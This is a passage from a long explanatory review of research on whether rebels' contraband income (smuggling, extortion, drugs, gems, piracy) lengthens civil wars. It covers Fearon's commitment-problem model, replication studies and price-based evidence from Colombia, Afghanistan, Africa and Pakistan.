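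The estimate for extortion is especially imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half the usual chance of a war ending to 20% above it. Extortion could therefore lengthen wars as much as smuggling does, or shorten them slightly.

The evidence for a difference is stronger in a model that also adjusts for world region. The coefficients are −0.65 for smuggling and −0.16 for extortion, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. For the number of resources, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Smuggling has the larger estimate in every version, but all the versions use the same wars, so they don't independently confirm one another.

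Another model separates groups that use only one method from groups that use both. Compared with wars in which rebels do neither, a war's chance of ending is about 55% as high when they only smuggle, 70% as high when they only extort and 48% as high when they do both. If extortion put rebels in serious danger, those who do both might fight shorter wars than those who only smuggle. The estimates suggest slightly longer wars instead, but they are too imprecise to be conclusive.

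The result for minerals is harder to explain. When Conrad and colleagues split extortion by type of resource, extorting mineral producers predicted significantly longer wars. Extortion involving drugs, oil or lootable resources as a group had no consistent link with duration. They treated minerals as an exception to a general rule that extortion makes no difference. Because they tested four categories, the one significant result could be luck. But mines are fixed, well-known sites that a government should find easiest to retake, so if the argument about mobility is right, extortion should be least likely to predict a long war there.

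The data reasonably support a link between smuggling and longer wars, which Conrad and colleagues describe as correlational, but they provide much less support for the claim that extortion has no such link.

### Floods, earthquakes and piracy

Natural disasters offer a different test because rebels do not cause them. If extortion makes a group dependent on one place, a disaster should hurt it more than it hurts a smuggling group. Tominaga and Lee tested this on 93 conflicts between governments and rebel groups from 1991 to 2011, and compared smuggling with extortion in the 45 where the rebels had resource income. They counted a group as resilient in a given year if it kept fighting, won or signed a peace agreement. They counted it as failing if the government defeated it, it agreed to a ceasefire, or the fighting caused fewer than 25 deaths.

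In years without disasters, groups that extorted were more resilient than groups that smuggled, contrary to what one would expect from Conrad and colleagues' argument. The advantage shrank as disasters became more severe, and Tominaga and Lee estimated that extortion became a clear disadvantage once disasters had killed, injured or displaced about 1.2 million people in a country in one year. Their coefficients imply that the two kinds of group did about equally well at the average severity in their sample. These results support the idea that extortion depends on a place, but also suggest that in years without disasters a steady income from that place may be worth more than mobility.

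The estimates behind this finding are shaky. Taken literally, the model implies that in a year without disasters, extorting instead of smuggling multiplies a group's odds of being resilient by more than 700,000. An estimate that extreme usually means that the sample, in this case 270 dyad-years, is too small for the model. The disaster figures also cover whole countries, so a flood may have struck nowhere near the rebels.

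The way Tominaga and Lee code success is also a problem. They use the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia as an example of vulnerability. It relied on local resources, was weakened by the 2004 tsunami, and then made peace with the government. But under their main definition, that peace agreement counts as resilience. They report similar results when they don't count settlements as resilience.

Prins, Phayal and Daxecker (2019) found in *Fueling rebellion* that piracy shortened civil wars when weaker rebel groups used it and prolonged them when stronger groups did. They chose piracy to study the effect of rebel income because its proceeds go more clearly to rebels than to governments, which is often not true of oil or diamonds. In an earlier project report, *Maritime Crime in Civil Conflict*, Prins and Daxecker (2018) suggested that a valuable income gives strong rebels a reason to keep fighting.

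This fits poorly with the argument about power to resist, since extra income ought to be most useful to weak groups struggling to survive. Prins and Daxecker also concluded from their results on oil and diamonds that insurgents cannot easily replace lost piracy income with other resources. That is a reason to doubt that rebels can always diversify their illegal income easily, although pirates may be less adaptable than smugglers. Piracy appears in only 22 of the 1,447 dyad-years in the Rebel Contraband Dataset, so any difference between weak and strong pirate groups may depend on a handful of cases.

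### Extortion and rebel government

Extortion might also lengthen wars by encouraging rebels to govern. *Complicating the Curse* (2026), a Princeton University undergraduate thesis, compared how rebels earn money from resources with the institutions they set up. Extortion was associated with taxation, constitutions, infrastructure and education, but smuggling only with more policing. Groups that stole resources or sold booty futures almost never provided schools or health care. The thesis argues that rebels who stay close to production depend on civilian labour and have more to administer.

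A group that collects taxes and runs schools may be harder to uproot than one that only passes through. If so, Conrad and colleagues could have missed part of the effect of extortion, because their models hold territorial control constant. Any extra years a group gains by using extortion money to hold territory would count as an effect of territorial control.

It is less clear that extortion makes rebels depend on civilians. Whitaker, Walsh and Conrad (2019) argued in *Natural Resource Exploitation and Sexual Violence by Rebel Groups* that groups that extort producers rely less on the local population. Both arguments could be partly right, since a group might need miners to keep working but not need their goodwill.

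Extortion is also hard to distinguish from taxation. *Beyond Greed*, a study of why armed groups tax, places the two on a spectrum from coercion to consent and associates taxation with publicly known rules. A band that robs miners every week and a rebel government that charges them a fixed levy, backed by the threat of force, could both count as extorting in the Rebel Contraband Dataset. If the levy helps the rebel government last but robbery does nothing for the band, a single coefficient for extortion will average the two effects, and extortion may appear to have no effect.

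## Why would contraband money prolong a war?

Contraband money can keep a weak rebel group fighting, but that alone does not explain a long war. If neither side can win, both could save lives and money by dividing whatever they are fighting over. Fearon argued that they often fail to do so because the rebels expect the government to break the deal later, and that contraband income makes this problem worse. Other researchers point to commanders who profit from the fighting, the kind of recruits that money attracts, and soldiers who do business with the rebels. Case studies give each of these ideas some support, but they also include wars that resource money probably shortened.

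### A deal that both sides want but cannot trust

A common explanation for long wars is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and that fighting gradually reveals them. Fearon found this plausible early in a war, but he doubted that either side could still be hiding much after many years of fighting that had barely changed. In Sri Lanka, for instance, both sides fought on in the hope of winning through luck and effort, and he found it hard to believe that secret information made either more confident than the other.

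He proposed a commitment problem instead. In his model, a government and a rebel group compete for a region that is worth 1 a year to whoever fully controls it. In peacetime the government is usually strong, but each year there is a probability *ε* that a recession, the loss of foreign aid or a power struggle in the capital leaves it weak. Each year the government decides what share of the region's revenue and power to keep and leaves the rest to local leaders, who are the potential rebels. They have to accept their share while the government is strong, but can start a war when it is weak.

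In any year of war, the rebels win with probability *α* and keep the region permanently. The government wins with probability *β*, and peace returns until the rebels next get a chance to fight. Otherwise there is a stalemate, and each side decides whether to keep fighting. If the government stops, the rebels get the region; if the rebels stop, peace returns on the government's terms.

During the war the rebels earn *kR* a year and the government earns *kG*. Each figure is what that side takes from the region through taxes, plunder or contraband, minus what the fighting costs it, and either can be negative. Because war is destructive, Fearon assumed that *kR* and *kG* add up to less than 1, so there is always some division of the region that both sides would prefer to fighting.

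Suppose that the government keeps the whole region whenever there is peace, and that the rebels, expecting this, fight whenever they can. Neither side then gains by stopping if both of these conditions hold:

*kR* ≥ −*αδ* / (1 − *δ*)

*kG* ≥ −*βδ* / (1 − (1 − *ε*)*δ*)

Here *δ* is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year.

If each side has a 5% chance of winning a war in any year (*α* = *β* = 0.05), the war has a 10% chance of ending each year and lasts 1/(*α* + *β*) = 10 years on average. Victory would give the rebels the whole region from the next year on. If the region is worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, that prize is worth 0.9 for the first year, 0.81 for the next and so on, or 9 in total. A 5% chance of winning it is worth 0.45, so the rebels fight on as long as they lose less than 45% of the region's yearly value each year.

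The government will tolerate a smaller cost, because its victory lasts only until the rebels next find it weak. If it is weak in one year out of ten on average, it gives up the region once the war costs it more than about 0.24 a year. Fearon used this condition to explain why Britain and France, which were unwilling to pay much to keep most of their colonies, let them go without a fight. The main exceptions, such as French Algeria and Portuguese Angola, were colonies where economic interests or settlers gave the government a strong reason to stay.

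In this model, contraband matters most for rebels who have little hope of winning. If their chance of victory is only 1% a year, they can bear a net loss of just 0.09. If it is zero, they keep fighting only if their income from the war at least covers its costs. That is hard for a group without a foreign backer, but an opium trade may make it possible. If neither side can win and both at least break even, the war never ends.

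### How a higher income makes peace harder

Rebels who earn well from contraband during a war still have reason to settle, since some division of the region would always leave them better off than fighting. But they need a larger share before they will give up the war. A larger share also gives the government more to gain by taking everything back once it is strong, so the rebels can trust it less to keep the deal.

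In the same example, suppose the government breaks even during the war and is weak in one year out of ten. The table applies Fearon's formulas to permanent, fixed divisions of the region.

| Rebels' net income per year of war | Smallest share the rebels would accept | Largest share a strong government would let them keep |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% | 37% |
| 0 | 27% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 37% |

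The last column stays the same because it depends only on what the government could get by cheating. A strong government that breaks the deal takes the whole region at once and holds it until the rebels can fight back. This is worth as much to it as a permanent 63% share, so it will not honour a deal that gives it less. Rebels who earn 0.2 a year want at least 39%, and the two demands add up to more than the whole region.

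Both sides would still be better off with a deal. When the rebels earn 0.2 a year, continuing the war is worth only about 14% of the region to the government, so while the war lasts, both sides would prefer an even split to fighting on. The rebels reject the split because they expect the government to break the agreement once it recovers.

A stable government makes this worse. If it is weak in only one year out of twenty, it has less to fear from cheating and will let the rebels keep at most 23%. Even rebels who only break even want 26%.

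The government's own wartime income also makes peace harder to reach, though less so in this example. An extra 0.1 a year raises the rebels' minimum share by about six percentage points if they receive it, but raises the government's minimum by only about two and a half points if the government does.

These figures are for fixed shares, the only kind Fearon considered in a 2002 draft. In the published article, he also allowed the government to give the rebels more in weak years and less in strong ones. This makes some additional deals possible and, in the example, raises the income at which peace becomes impossible from about 0.17 to about 0.34.

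This argument alone does not explain how long wars last. For any given set of numbers, the model either allows a stable deal or does not, and if it does not, the average war lasts 1/(*α* + *β*) years however much the rebels earn. Fearon therefore added the assumption that unexpected events during a war sometimes make a deal possible, and are more likely to do so when the two sides' minimum demands are close together. In the example, rebels who earn 0.2 a year want about two percentage points more than the government would let them keep, so a small change could make a deal possible. Rebels who earn 0.5 want about twenty points more, so the war could last a long time.

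Fearon presented the whole argument as a conjecture that fits the record. If it is right, wars with contraband funding should end in peace agreements less often than other wars. Conrad and colleagues found no significant link between smuggling and peace agreements. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because they may have had too few agreements to detect a link.

The war in Aceh, a gas-rich province of Indonesia, fits the argument better. A 2001 autonomy law promised the province about 70% of its oil and gas revenue for several years, but the war went on. The 2005 peace agreement promised much the same share, but monitors from the European Union and Southeast Asia supervised it. Fearon had suggested that such international monitoring might help. But by 2005 the army had also weakened the rebels, and the tsunami had devastated the province, so Aceh is not a clear test of the argument.

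Sierra Leone's 1999 Lomé agreement put Foday Sankoh, leader of the rebel Revolutionary United Front, in charge of a commission that was to oversee the country's diamonds. Less than a year later, his fighters broke the agreement by taking hundreds of United Nations peacekeepers hostage. Fearon's model leaves out betrayal by rebels, although he acknowledged that governments have their own reasons to distrust them.

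### What the rival explanations predict

Several other mechanisms could link contraband to long wars. More than one may operate in the same war, but they have different implications for when money should matter.

| Explanation | What should make a war longer | What should make it shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that rebels cannot trust | Higher income during the war, for either side | Outside monitors who make promises credible |
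| Money that keeps a weak side alive | Income for the weaker side | Income for the stronger side |
| War as a business | Commanders who earn more in war than in peace | A settlement that lets them keep the business |
| A valuable future prize | Wealth in the ground, even if nobody is extracting it | News that the prize is worth less |
| Undisciplined recruits | Money that attracts fighters whom leaders cannot control | The end of their pay |
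| Cooperation between enemies | A trade from which both sides profit | A quarrel over the proceeds |

Under Fearon's formula for the average length of a war, contraband money can lengthen or shorten the fighting. If the government and the rebels each have a 5% chance of winning in a given year, the average war lasts 10 years. Money that helps the rebels resist lowers the government's chance of winning, and if that chance falls to 2%, the average rises to about 14 years. But the rebels may also buy weapons that help them win. If their chance rises to 10% while the government's stays at 5%, the average falls to less than 7 years. Fearon found that a better chance of rebel victory always makes a negotiated settlement less likely, so the same weapons could shorten the war and still make it harder to end by agreement.

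In *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?*, Ross (2004) looked for effects like these in thirteen wars where resources seemed especially likely to have played a part. He found that resources lengthened some of the wars and shortened others. The clearest example of a longer war is Angola, where diamonds replaced the foreign backing UNITA had lost.

Two of the short wars took place in neighbouring countries. In Congo-Brazzaville in 1997, Denis Sassou-Nguesso, reportedly with help from oil interests, won power in about four months. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Laurent Kabila's rebels signed deals with foreign mining companies before taking the capital, and won within a year. These sales of booty futures financed a side that was already advancing. Foreign troops also fought for the winners in both wars, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

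Governments can sell future rights too. In 1995 Sierra Leone's government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, and reportedly paid for it partly with diamond concessions. The company drove the rebels back from the capital and out of the main diamond area, and the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in 1996. The agreement collapsed in 1997, but for a time diamonds had helped the army more than the rebels.

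### When commanders profit from the fighting

A commander who lives off contraband may prefer the war to any peace on offer. Fearon ruled this out by assuming that the two sides' wartime incomes add up to less than the region is worth in peacetime. The assumption is reasonable for farmland or oil, but less so for illegal goods. Opium may be worth a great deal to rebels who control their own territory and very little to a regional government that has to enforce the law. If peace would destroy the trade, the leaders on both sides could gain more from the war than from any legal division of the region, and then no deal would attract them both, even if they trusted each other to keep it.

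If commanders do treat war as a business, they should make peace when it lets them keep the business. Something like this happened in Cambodia in 1996, when Ieng Sary, a senior Khmer Rouge leader, broke with the movement and took with him the commanders around Pailin, a district rich in gems and timber. He received an amnesty, and he and his followers kept control of the district. The resources that had funded the war thus helped to buy off some of the people fighting it.

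Angola shows why it is hard to tell a business motive from distrust. By the Global Witness estimates, UNITA earned more from diamonds in 1996 and 1997, after the 1994 peace agreement, than in each of the three years before 1995. Its income depended on holding the diamond fields, which required an army but not full-scale war. A leader who cared only about money would therefore have resisted disarming, and so would one who feared what the government would do to a disarmed group.

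The prospect of controlling a valuable region could explain Lujala's finding about untapped oil and gas. In Fearon's model, raising the region's value to whoever controls it makes peace harder, just as raising wartime income does. However, stopping the rebels' sales would do little about resources they have not begun to sell.

### Recruits who come for the money

In *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005), Jeremy Weinstein examined how money changes a rebel group when its leaders cannot easily tell which recruits are committed to the cause. A leader without money can offer only hardship now and a promise of rewards after victory, which mostly attracts believers. A leader who can pay immediately also attracts people who want the pay, and over time these opportunists crowd out the believers.

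Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) compares the Shining Path's branch in Peru's Upper Huallaga Valley, a major coca-growing area, with the rest of the movement. The branch had drug money and was less disciplined. Comparing two parts of one organisation removes many of the differences in ideology and history that complicate comparisons between rebel groups, although the valley differed from the rest of Peru in other ways besides coca.

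The argument is mainly about how rebels treat civilians, and its implications for the length of wars are mixed. Fighters who rob villagers lose the shelter and information they need to win, and a leader who cannot control them cannot make them observe a ceasefire. Both problems should prolong a war. But people who joined for the pay should leave when it stops, so a group of opportunists may collapse quickly after losing a mine or smuggling route.

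Walsh and colleagues found that groups with resource income killed more civilians, which fits Weinstein's account of their behaviour but does not show that indiscipline made their wars longer. Money does not always ruin discipline. The FARC earned money from coca for decades, but it kept strict control over its ordinary fighters and did not pay them wages. Most of them laid down their weapons after the 2016 peace agreement. Discipline seems to depend largely on whether leaders spend contraband income on wages or keep it for the organisation.

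### Enemies who share the profits

Soldiers and rebels sometimes profit from the same trade. During the war in Sierra Leone, people called soldiers who joined in the looting "sobels", meaning soldiers by day and rebels by night. In Cambodia, government officials took a share of the profits from timber cut in Khmer Rouge areas and sold to Thailand. An officer who earns money this way has little reason to attack his business partners, so the war may drag on with few battles.

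If cooperation brings deaths below the Uppsala threshold, the conflict drops out of the usual data, so cooperation could prolong a dispute while appearing to shorten the war.

Ross thought that cooperation between enemies often reduced the violence, but a later attempt to replicate his study cast doubt on this. Megan Becker, who led the replication, told Bogdanoski in *What We Can Learn through Replication in Qualitative Research* that Ross had examined nine cases of fighting over resources and judged that cooperation made the conflict less intense in eight. Her team also found cooperation in eight of the nine, but judged that it had reduced the intensity in only two. Enemies who trade with each other evidently often keep killing each other, which weakens the idea of a comfortable stalemate, although it does not show that cooperation has no effect on how long wars last.

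### Coding the thirteen wars again

The replication began as an undergraduate course. Ross had not written a codebook, so the students first had to work out from his article what would count as evidence for each mechanism. *Qualitative Replication as a Pedagogical Approach to Teaching Research Methods* (Becker 2020) describes how several students then worked on each war independently. Ross met the class and shared his case notes.

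The published version, *Replicating the Resource Curse* (Becker, Markowitz and colleagues, 2024), covers ten possible pathways from resources to conflict in each of the thirteen wars. The team coded the wars once from Ross's original 78 sources and again from more than 500 sources, with updated end dates because all thirteen wars had ended by then. About 75% of Ross's findings held up.

The replication by Becker and colleagues found stronger evidence than Ross did that looting resources goes with longer wars and that resources lead governments to repress people. But it overturned his conclusions about how wars begin. Ross had found little sign that rebels paid their start-up costs by looting resources, or that grievances over resources helped to cause wars, while the replication found evidence of both.

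The finding about start-up costs may also matter for the length of wars. If contraband lets some groups rebel that could not otherwise have afforded to, it may add wars fought by weak groups, which tend to be long. Contraband-funded wars would then be longer on average even if the money did not prolong wars that would have happened anyway.

The replication is more convincing about the quality of Ross's coding than about how common each mechanism is. Ross picked wars in which resources probably mattered, so both studies were likely to find many links between resources and conflict. The replication also used more than six times as many sources, which made it more likely that at least one would mention a given mechanism. This may partly explain the stronger evidence on looting. The coders still had to judge how long each war would have lasted without the money, which sources cannot settle directly.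 Becker told Bogdanoski that a follow-up project would extend the analysis from thirteen wars to 46, which should give a better idea of whether these mechanisms are common outside the cases Ross chose.

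## Does contraband prolong wars, or do long wars breed contraband?

Contraband probably prolongs some wars, but long wars also give rebels the time and the need to start trading it. In Angola, Cambodia and Colombia, rebels had fought for a decade or more before they sold much contraband, so the trade cannot explain why those wars had already lasted so long. Studies that use changes in world prices suggest that resource money can cause violence, although higher opium prices seem to have reduced it in Afghanistan. Most of these studies measure violence in a given place and month or year, which is only indirect evidence about the length of a war.

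### Time to find something to sell

By Ross's count, insurgents in Afghanistan fought for four years before they began to sell large quantities of contraband. The delay was ten years in Angola, eleven in Cambodia and almost twenty in Colombia. The Angolan figure may be too low, since Ross elsewhere says UNITA turned to gems about five years later. Either way, three of the four wars had already outlasted the typical civil war before these sales began. Fearon, whose data show the strongest link between contraband and long wars, acknowledged that any group that survives may drift into the drug trade.

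Drift of this kind could produce a large gap in duration even if contraband had no effect on how wars end. Suppose every war has a 10% chance of ending each year, and rebels have a 1.5% chance each year of taking up contraband. About one war in eight then becomes a contraband war, close to the share in Fearon's data. Those wars last about 19 years on average and the others about 9, because rebels who lose in their second year rarely have time to start trading contraband. The ratio is a little over two, not far below Fearon's adjusted multiplier of 2.6.

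The example is extreme, because some rebels sell contraband from the start, particularly in wars that began after the Cold War. But Ross points out that contraband was less important before about 1980. Rebels who began fighting in 1965 were therefore more likely to have the opportunity to sell it if their war lasted until 1990 than if it ended in 1970. Among ongoing wars, the share with contraband funding rose from 19% in 1988 to 32% in 1999.

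Accurate dates remove much of this problem. If an analyst counts a war as a contraband war only from the year the sales begin, the false effect in the example disappears, because wars with and without contraband have the same 10% chance of ending in any given year. Fearon marked each war only once, so his data do not allow this. Conrad and colleagues used yearly data and still found that smuggling was associated with longer wars. Their result is less vulnerable to reverse causation than Fearon's, although they seem to have treated wars that were already old in 1990 as new, which would bring some of the problem back.

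### Remote places and guerrilla wars

Even with perfect dates, we could not be sure that contraband prolongs wars, because the groups that take it up may already be harder to defeat than others. One possible reason is a weak state. Ross suggests that weak rule of law may keep manufacturers away and leave a country dependent on resource exports, and that it also makes civil war more likely. Such a state would also struggle to police a coca-growing valley or defeat rebels who live there.

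The way rebels fight is another possible reason. Balcells and Kalyvas (2012), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, compared the lengths of 142 civil wars that had ended:

| Type of war | How the two sides fight | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Lightly armed rebels avoid direct battle with a stronger army | 113 months |
| Conventional | Both sides have heavy weapons and hold front lines | 40 months |
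| Symmetric non-conventional | Both sides are poorly armed | 49 months |

Irregular wars still lasted significantly longer when Balcells and Kalyvas adjusted for rough terrain, income, population, the size of the country's armed forces and other factors. They describe irregular war as a strategy of evasion and survival, and say it tends to begin in isolated regions with difficult terrain. Drug crops and gems are often found in the same regions, so guerrillas who would have lasted nine years anyway are also more likely to have something to sell. The gap in duration between irregular and conventional wars is about as large as Fearon's multiplier for contraband, so ignoring the type of warfare could badly distort his estimate.

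However, contraband funding became more common after 1991, while guerrilla warfare became less common. Irregular wars made up 66% of major civil wars during the Cold War and 26% after 1991. Adjusting for the type of warfare can also hide part of the effect of contraband money. If diamonds let a guerrilla group buy artillery and fight a short conventional war, a comparison restricted to guerrilla wars will miss that effect.

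Matching is a common response to these difficulties, and Conrad and colleagues used it as a check. The analyst pairs each case in which rebels earn contraband income with a case in which they do not, choosing pairs that are similar in recorded characteristics such as terrain, national income and distance from the capital. The analyst then drops cases that have no close match. This avoids comparing a jungle insurgency with a failed coup, and makes the result depend less on the exact form of the statistical model.

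Matching cannot account for characteristics that nobody recorded. A skilled commander, for example, may be better both at keeping a group alive and at finding smugglers to work with, and two wars that look identical in the data can differ in how skilled the commanders are. Matching also cannot show whether the trade or the group's staying power came first if the analyst matches on conditions recorded after the trade began. Rebels may hold territory, for instance, because the trade had already given them money.

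In *Civil War*, a review of the field, Blattman and Miguel (2009) complained that cross-country studies rarely established causes convincingly. Such studies also tested theories about armed groups on data about whole countries, and often treated a failure to find an effect as proof that none existed. Blattman and Miguel recommended more research on groups, communities and individuals within countries, but warned that its findings might not apply elsewhere. Much of the better causal evidence has come from such research.

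### Mines, oil fields and world prices

Collier and colleagues used world prices to compare whole wars. Other researchers use them to compare places within a country. They test whether violence near mines, relative to violence elsewhere in the same country and year, rises with the price of what the mines produce. This controls for anything that affects the whole country equally, such as an election.

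*This Mine is Mine!*, a working paper by Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and tracked violence in each from 1997 to 2010, along with the world price of the main mineral mined there. When that price was one standard deviation higher, the chance of violence in a mining area in a given year rose from 16.5% to 20.3%. The working paper covered 27 minerals and attributed between 13% and 21% of the average level of violence in African countries to the rise in mineral prices over the period. The published version (Berman and colleagues, 2017) covered 14 minerals and put the figure at up to a quarter.

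This violence included riots and protests as well as rebellion, and a higher price can cause a labour dispute or a battle. The mines were mostly large operations run by multinational companies or governments. The data left out small and illegal mines, where rebels more often make their money, although many of these may lie in the same mineral-rich areas.

Berman and colleagues found that a group that captured a mining area in battle became more likely to commit violence elsewhere in the country in the following years. They concluded that mines help groups pay for further fighting. But a group strong enough to capture a mine may already have been expanding.

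Higher prices can also move violence from one place to another. *Refineries, Pipelines and Petroleum Fields* (Dreher, Pan and Herrmann, 2026) used monthly data on low- and middle-income countries from 1989 to 2021. It estimated that a rise of about 55% in the world oil price increased the monthly chance of armed conflict in grid squares with oil by about 8%, from a base of 0.69%. Conflict became less likely in nearby squares without oil.

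Dreher and colleagues estimated the net effect by comparing the lowest oil price in the period, in December 1998, with the peak in July 2008. At the higher price, the monthly chance of conflict was 0.51 percentage points higher in squares with oil, but 0.13 to 0.18 points lower in the squares around them. Because there were far more surrounding squares, the average across all squares fell by 0.02 points. When they gave more weight to squares where conflict was already likely, the average rose by 0.02 points. High prices therefore seem to have drawn fighting towards oil without clearly increasing the total.

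This may help explain why earlier results conflict. Dreher and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Blair and colleagues of 46 natural experiments, which found no consistent average effect of commodity prices on conflict. Higher prices for labour-intensive crops often went with less violence, while higher oil prices more often went with more violence.

Results also vary by region. Denly, Findley and colleagues (2023), in *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*, compiled the locations of 197 resources in Africa, the Middle East, Asia, Latin America and Europe. A war can change prices within a country, so they used US and world market prices to isolate changes that came from outside. They found the strongest support for a link between resource wealth and conflict in Africa. In Latin America, places with more resource wealth had less conflict in all their models. The African results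 on mines may therefore be a poor guide to other continents.

### Coca in Colombia and opium in Afghanistan

A higher price for a resource can increase violence by making the resource more worth fighting over, but it can also reduce violence by raising the incomes of people who might otherwise join an armed group. Dube and Vargas (2013) found both effects in Colombia. Violence rose in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose, but fell in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices rose. Coffee needs far more workers than oil, so a high coffee price raises many more incomes.

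Coca also needs many workers, but it seems to have increased violence in Colombia. In *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?*, Angrist and Kugler studied the disruption of the "air bridge", the flights that carried coca paste into Colombia from Peru and Bolivia. Production then shifted to Colombia, where farmers came to harvest most of the world's coca. Because this shift began with the flights and not with the Colombian war, it is a better test than comparing coca-growing areas with others. Gehring, Langlotz and Kienberger (2023), in *Stimulant or depressant?*, cite the study as evidence that cocaine money fuelled violence.

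Gehring and colleagues found the opposite for opium in Afghanistan. They combined the international heroin price with a measure of how well poppies grow in each of the country's 398 districts, and tracked battle deaths from 2002 to 2014. A price rise should matter most where the soil, water and climate suit the crop. In a perfectly suitable district, a 10% rise in the heroin price reduced battle deaths the following year by about 6.75%. By their rough calculation, Afghanistan would have had 1,896 fewer battle deaths in 2009 if the 2008 price had been as high as in 2001.

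Gehring and colleagues attribute this mainly to the work that opium provides. A hectare of poppies takes about 360 days of labour, compared with 64 for irrigated wheat. After prices rose, households in districts suited to poppies ate better and owned more. Insurgents also shifted towards attacks that needed fewer people, as one would expect if fighters became harder to recruit.

Gehring and colleagues try to explain why drug money has different effects in Colombia and Afghanistan by looking at whether the government enforces its drug ban and whether armed groups compete for the trade. The table shows the effect they expect from a higher drug price.

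| | Several groups compete | One side is in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Government enforces the ban** | More violence | Mixed |
| **Government does not enforce it** | Mixed | Less violence |

They place much of Colombia in the top left of the table, because the government there tried to suppress coca while several armed groups fought over it. In Afghanistan, violence fell most in districts that the Taliban probably controlled, while the effect in government-controlled and contested districts was indistinguishable from zero. A group that taxes farmers and has no serious rivals has good reason to keep the peace at harvest time.

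Less violence in a Taliban district does not mean that opium money shortened the war. The Taliban pooled some of their revenue centrally and could have spent it on attacks elsewhere, although Gehring and colleagues found no increase in violence at the province level. Violence may also have been low because the Taliban were strong in those districts. A movement that earns a steady income from areas its enemy rarely contests is well able to keep fighting, and the Taliban were still fighting when they took Kabul in 2021.

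### Charity and bombings in Pakistan

The clearest evidence that extra money leads to extra attacks comes from charitable donations in Pakistan. Just before Ramadan, the government takes 2.5% of the bank deposits of Sunni Muslims whose balance exceeds the value of about 612 grams of silver. When silver is expensive, this threshold rises, fewer people pay the levy, and those who escape it give more to charity themselves. Several militant groups have had legal charities, so some of this money can reach them.

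Limodio (2022), in *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks*, used the silver price to study attacks in 1,750 Pakistani cities between 1970 and 2018. When the price was one standard deviation above its average, the monthly chance of an attack in a Sunni-majority city rose by a further 0.48 percentage points in the month Ramadan began and the month after. The average monthly chance across all cities was 0.75%. Sunni groups were responsible for most of the increase.

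Several details suggest that money was the cause. Bombings and armed assaults increased, while cheaper forms of violence, such as kidnappings, did not. Limodio found no similar effect around Eid al-Adha, when Muslims also give to charity but the silver price does not affect how much they give. The increase was larger where online forums contained more recruitment messages, which suggests that money is most useful to groups that already have people. Attacks did not clearly fall in later months, so the groups do not seem to have simply brought forward attacks they had already planned.

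The size of the effect is less certain. The average donation rose by only about 8%, and Limodio could not observe how much of the money reached militants. *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment and Attacks*, another version of the study, estimated that 10% more money produces about 2.5% more attacks. That response is much weaker than the increase in the chance of an attack would suggest.

Limodio concluded that the groups could not easily save money or move it, since otherwise they would have had no reason to spend it in the city and month where it arrived. If rebels elsewhere are similarly short of cash, a steady income from smuggling should matter greatly to their survival. However, a movement with a large central treasury may be better at saving and moving money, and Limodio cautions that the results are specific to Pakistan.

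### When the fighting comes first

Violence can also increase the supply of contraband. Lind, Moene and Willumsen (2014) found that Western military casualties raised opium production in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2007, according to Gehring and colleagues' summary. If fighting increases opium production while opium income reduces fighting, a simple correlation between opium and violence combines two opposite effects, and its sign depends on which is stronger. Gehring and colleagues therefore compared each year's violence with the previous year's heroin price.

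Rebels also change how they earn money during a war. Haass (2021), in *Insurgency and Ivory*, calculated that almost 20% of rebel groups between 1990 and 2012 started or stopped extracting at least one type of resource partway through a conflict. A country's deposits and forests change little over a few years, so their presence alone cannot explain these changes.

Haass argued that rebels turn to resources when they compete with the government for territory. The contest weakens policing and border controls, which makes it easier to sell illegal goods. Rebels also need money to fund the contest, and they can win civilian support by letting civilians share in the trade. The Taliban, for example, went from taxing opium to taking part in every stage of the business after donations from the Gulf states dried up.

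In data on 270 groups, those with moderate control of territory used about 25% more types of resource crime than those with none. Groups with high control hardly differed from those with none, perhaps because they could tax the population instead or feared international sanctions. These figures measure how many types of resource crime groups used, not how much they earned.

Haass also used elephant poaching as a more direct measure. Rangers at monitoring sites in Africa record the elephant carcasses they find and whether poachers killed the animals. Haass compared the share of illegal deaths at each site with signs that rebels were trying to control the area, such as setting up bases, seizing territory or attacking civilians. Such efforts raised poaching rates by 9% to 36%. Conflict events in general had a much weaker effect, so the increase does not seem to result simply from disorder.

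The monitoring sites cover only about 22% of the elephants' known and possible range, and ivory is a minor source of income for most rebels. Rebels might also move into an area because of its elephants, although Haass controlled for permanent differences between sites. Still, few other types of contraband allow anyone to observe extraction as it happens.

These results complicate the comparison between wars with contraband and wars without it. Groups that are strong enough to contest territory but too weak to secure it turn to contraband, and they also tend to fight for a long time. Contraband could therefore be a sign of a long war even where it does nothing to prolong it. Contraband and long wars can also reinforce each other, as they seem to have done for UNITA after it lost its foreign backing.

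### From violent places to long wars

Violence can become more frequent without lasting longer. In the mining areas that Berman and colleagues studied, the chance of violence in a given year rose from 16.5% to 20.3% when prices were higher. This increase could occur if violent periods lasted about 29% longer and quiet periods stayed the same length, or if quiet periods were about 22% shorter and violent periods stayed the same length.

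Berman and colleagues report that their results held when they modelled the beginning and end of violence separately, which is some evidence that high prices make local violence more persistent. But a war can continue while any one square is quiet, and riots and local feuds that have little to do with a war can keep a square violent for years.

Comparing places within one country can also hide the effect that matters most for the length of a war. Suppose a rebel group spends its diamond income evenly across the country. Violence then rises as much in areas without diamonds as in areas with them, so the comparison shows no effect, even if the money sustains the whole rebellion. The opposite error occurs when fighting moves towards a valuable resource, as it seems to with oil. The comparison then shows a large effect although the country as a whole is no more violent.

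Money can help rebels win as well as survive, so more attacks may even mean a shorter war. Researchers cannot tell from a count of attacks in one month whether the money will prolong the war or shorten it.

These studies provide evidence for one step in the argument. The results from Pakistan show that armed groups can be short of money and will fight more when they get it, and the results on captured mines suggest that these groups can spend income from one place on violence in another. Both findings make it more plausible that contraband keeps some rebellions going, but they don't include an estimate of how many years it adds. The price study by Collier and colleagues did measure the length of wars, but it left out drugs and most smuggled goods.

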